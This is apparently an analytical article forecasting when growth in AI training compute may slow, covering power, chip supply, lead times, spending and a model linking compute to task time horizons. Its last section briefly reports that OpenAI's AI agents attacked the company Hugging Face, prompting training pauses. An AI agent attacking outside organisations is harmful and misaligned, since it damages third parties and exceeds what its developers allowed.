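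| What keeps growing | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Wait for 400 times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 3.7 years | March 2029 |
| Everything except the length of runs | 3.6 | 6.5 months | 4.7 years | March 2030 |
| Training compute, at the pace of chip sales | 2.5 | 9 months | 6.5 years | January 2032 |
| Only chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 20.9 months | 15 years | July 2040 |

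Growth would probably slow partway. If it stays fivefold a year until May 2027, when training runs may stop getting longer, and is 3.6-fold a year after that, the target would be reached in September 2029. A drop to 2.5-fold a year at the start of 2029 would delay that by less than four months, because most of the doublings would already have happened. For a target 100 times higher, the delay from the same drop would be almost 21 months.

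### The 2024 projection and where it stands

When Epoch AI made its projection, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four possible limits would allow by then.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
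| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay while data pass through the model and between chips. It sets a minimum time for each training step, and a large model needs many steps in sequence.

Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips that drew about 27 megawatts with their supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts, enough for roughly six million American homes.

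The estimate for data depends heavily on how much text a model needs for its size. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, may do best with 240 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under an older rule of thumb. At the higher ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would already need 400 trillion tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2030. Developers can reduce their need for new text by training on the same text several times, and Epoch AI thought that text written by AI models could add substantially to the supply.

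Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that the time chips spend moving data becomes a problem beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, developers would reach that level in autumn 2027. They might get past it by processing many more examples in each training step.

In July 2025, Grok 4's training compute matched the projection of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4. Epoch AI has published no estimate for a larger training run since then. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, includes an unofficial guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and another 2026 model known as Spud. That is about a third of what fourfold annual growth would require by November 2026. If the guess is right, the projection still requires a 200-fold increase.

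Planned hardware also falls short. A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 30% utilization needs about 28 million H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's list of planned data centres, should have 3.7 million by January 2028. In nine months it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 16-bit precision, an eighth of the target.

### Why runs should stop growing at about nine months

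If training runs keep getting 1.4 times as long each year, they will eventually become too long, because chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is in progress.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and has to choose the chips and methods when the run starts. A run of length L starts L years before that date, so its technology is L years old by the end. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

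L × e^(−gL)

A longer run gains time but uses worse technology. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best length of 1/g, the same time constant as in the astronomers' rule for when to buy a computer. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold:

g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40

1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

This simple version reproduces Epoch AI's central estimate, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The result depends mainly on algorithmic progress. The best length would be 12 months if efficiency only doubled each year, and less than six months if it grew sixfold.

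At the current rate, the largest runs reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth would then slow from fivefold to 3.6-fold (5 divided by 1.4). Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Epoch AI also thinks they could add newly bought chips mid-run, so a growing budget need not make long runs less attractive.

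### How far laboratories can outgrow chip supply

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as buyers rushed to get NVIDIA's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant. They may also reflect a lull before NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, which do not yet appear in the sales figures.

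The total stock of AI computing power grew faster than this, roughly tripling in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent purchases make up most of it.

A laboratory can grow faster than the supply by using a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The time until their share reaches a given limit is

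time = log(limit ÷ present share) ÷ log(laboratory growth ÷ world growth)

In You's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year and reaches 80% in a little under five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, reaching 80% takes three years.

After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Going from 20% to 100% is a fivefold gain, or 2.3 doublings, and it can happen only once. Within a laboratory, the final training run can likewise take a larger share of the company's chips, but never more than all of them. If gains in share provided a factor of 5 toward the 400-fold increase, growth in supply would have to provide the remaining factor of 80, which would take 4.8 years at 2.5-fold growth per year. If gains in share provided a factor of 10,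 it would take four years.

Competition for chips already seems to be increasing. You reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

Dean (2025) made a similar calculation in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. His figure of 18 million H100-equivalents for the stock at the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold.

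Dean expected growth to slow after 2027. In 2023, AI chips used only a few per cent of the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced production lines, so manufacturers could expand output by taking over lines that made other chips. Once AI takes up much of that capacity, further growth requires new factories. Dean estimated that growth in the number of chips would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If each chip also improved 1.35-fold a year, the supply of computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a 400-fold increase would take more than 11 years.

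### Build times, lead times and power

Developers have to order large amounts of computing power years in advance. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates the whole lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, at different levels of investment.

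| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

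Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Edelman and Ho expect them to fund a smaller step, then wait to see whether the resulting models earn money before deciding on the next. Their best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though elsewhere in the article they write eight months, so each wait is longer than the last.

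OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Edelman and Ho wrote, and its compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expect one around 2035. One extra year for each tenfold increase would add less than two years, but in their projection the delays accumulate.

Edelman and Ho pointed out that the slowdown applies more to a company's total compute than to its largest training run. A company could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips. They also acknowledged that lead times can shrink. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. In September 2025, they expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's later list shows a very large part of it running by January 2028.

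The slowdown had not arrived a year later. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to about 6 million in January 2028. The largest site planned for that date would have 3.7 million, which implies a doubling time of almost 11 months. Companies may still announce larger sites, but sites take two years to build, so most of those due by then should already be under construction.

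Power looks like a weaker limit than it did in 2024. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest sites are now close to one gigawatt. At that pace, a site would reach the 2024 projection of 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. It later found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, had limited chip production in 2025.

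### What continued growth would cost

More chips and larger sites also cost more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each year the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers had risen 1.9-fold and their performance 2.5-fold.

Capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it on course for $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, the computing power bought grows 2.5-fold, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. If spending stopped growing, the computing power bought would grow only 1.49-fold a year.

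You calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and that it already uses up most of the cloud companies' operating profits. For the computing power bought to quadruple every year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. You concludes that such growth is possible only if AI first makes the economy grow much faster.

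So far, revenue has supported the spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this calculation very naive, but it sets a rough limit on how long growth can continue without slowing or transforming the economy.

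A slowdown in spending would not stop progress at once. Even with flat spending, companies keep adding chips to those they already have, and each new generation is better than the last.

### The Whitfill model of time horizons

Slower growth in compute matters to most people only if it slows improvement in what AI systems can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* using time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The research organisation METR, where Becker works, found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

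The model has two equations. In one, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, with C for training compute and A for algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

The other describes how research improves algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck, so the equation does not include the number or quality of researchers.

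Dividing the research equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, the two equations combine into

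growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 if algorithms stay the same. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

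They tested whether γ is constant on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of different sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so compute varies but algorithms hardly do. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. After setting aside differences in level between the groups, one shared slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because the larger Llama models were trained on too little text for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

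The results fit the model over about four orders of magnitude, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider them decisive. The results cover only two families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other tests. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence for the assumption that algorithmic progress slows when compute does. That assumption accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect.

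Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in September 2025. In the forecast, compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

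Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of their doublings fall after 2028. The delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, which the flattening line might suggest. Under that assumption, the model's delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

### What has overtaken the model's inputs

Time horizons have grown faster than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute later found that the 80% time horizon was doubling about every four months. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

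A working month has about 167 hours, so one-month tasks are 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. At four months per doubling, AI systems would complete them with 50% reliability around May 2027. Even at 14 months per doubling, half the old growth rate, they would reach that point in early 2030, three years before the model's delayed date.

This acceleration also doesn't fit the theory well. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. OpenAI's computing power then doubled every six months, quadrupling in each of 2024 and 2025, so time horizons should have doubled about as often, but they doubled considerably faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which suggests that a change in method added to the effect of compute.

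OpenAI has also expanded its plans and, according to You, expects more than 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, still slower than the threefold annual growth of the two years before. More compute before the slowdown leaves fewer doublings to complete after it, so the delays should be shorter than those in the model. The model's general result, that a slowdown delays harder tasks more, does not depend on these figures.

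### Whether AI could speed up research without more chips

If AI systems take over AI research, algorithms might improve faster even when compute does not. Whitfill and colleagues leave this possibility out of their forecast, which they say holds only until it happens. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson is unconvinced by the objection that such research would soon run out of compute for experiments, though he calls his article a rough research note.

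The answer to this question makes a large difference in the version of the Whitfill model that includes researchers. That version uses an estimate for OpenAI in which labour contributes about two thirds of the research input and experiments one third. If compute stopped growing but AI systems increased research labour tenfold each year, algorithms would still become about 4.3 times as efficient annually, which is more than the threefold progress assumed for the nine-month limit.

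However, this calculation assumes that labour can always replace experiments at the same rate. If some ideas can be tested only at large scale, extra labour would help less and less. AI systems working as researchers would also have to share chips with the experiments. Epoch AI considers the data behind both sides of the debate weak and has called for experiments to settle it.

### Who expects growth to continue

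Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) forecasts that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons these trends might change. In November 2026, Epoch AI still wrote that the trends appeared set to continue through 2030.

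Josh You and Edelman and Ho, who also work at Epoch AI, expect a slowdown. This conflicts less than it seems to with *AI in 2030*, which argues mainly that continued growth is feasible. You expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing quickly in 2026 and run out of room to increase their share a few years later. If growth stayed rapid until about 2029 and then slowed, a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would be delayed little, but larger runs would be delayed much more.

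The philosopher Toby Ord expects growth to slow sooner, and predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for good answers. Ord argues, among other things, that scaling up this training mainly increases the cost of running the finished model, which developers pay every time someone uses it rather than once, as with training.

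Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But cheaper use can also increase demand, and chips that are serving users are unavailable for training. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

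More efficient use of chips offsets part of this. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Slowing by choice

Developers can also slow down deliberately. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, it said it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

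A pause adds its own length to the wait, however distant the target, so a two-week pause makes little difference to a wait of several years. Repeated pauses would act like a lower growth rate. If developers stopped for one month in every four and growth stopped too, fivefold growth a year would become 3.3-fold, and the 400-fold increase would take five years instead of 3.7. The delay could be shorter, because new chips would keep arriving during each pause and developers could use them for a larger run afterwards.
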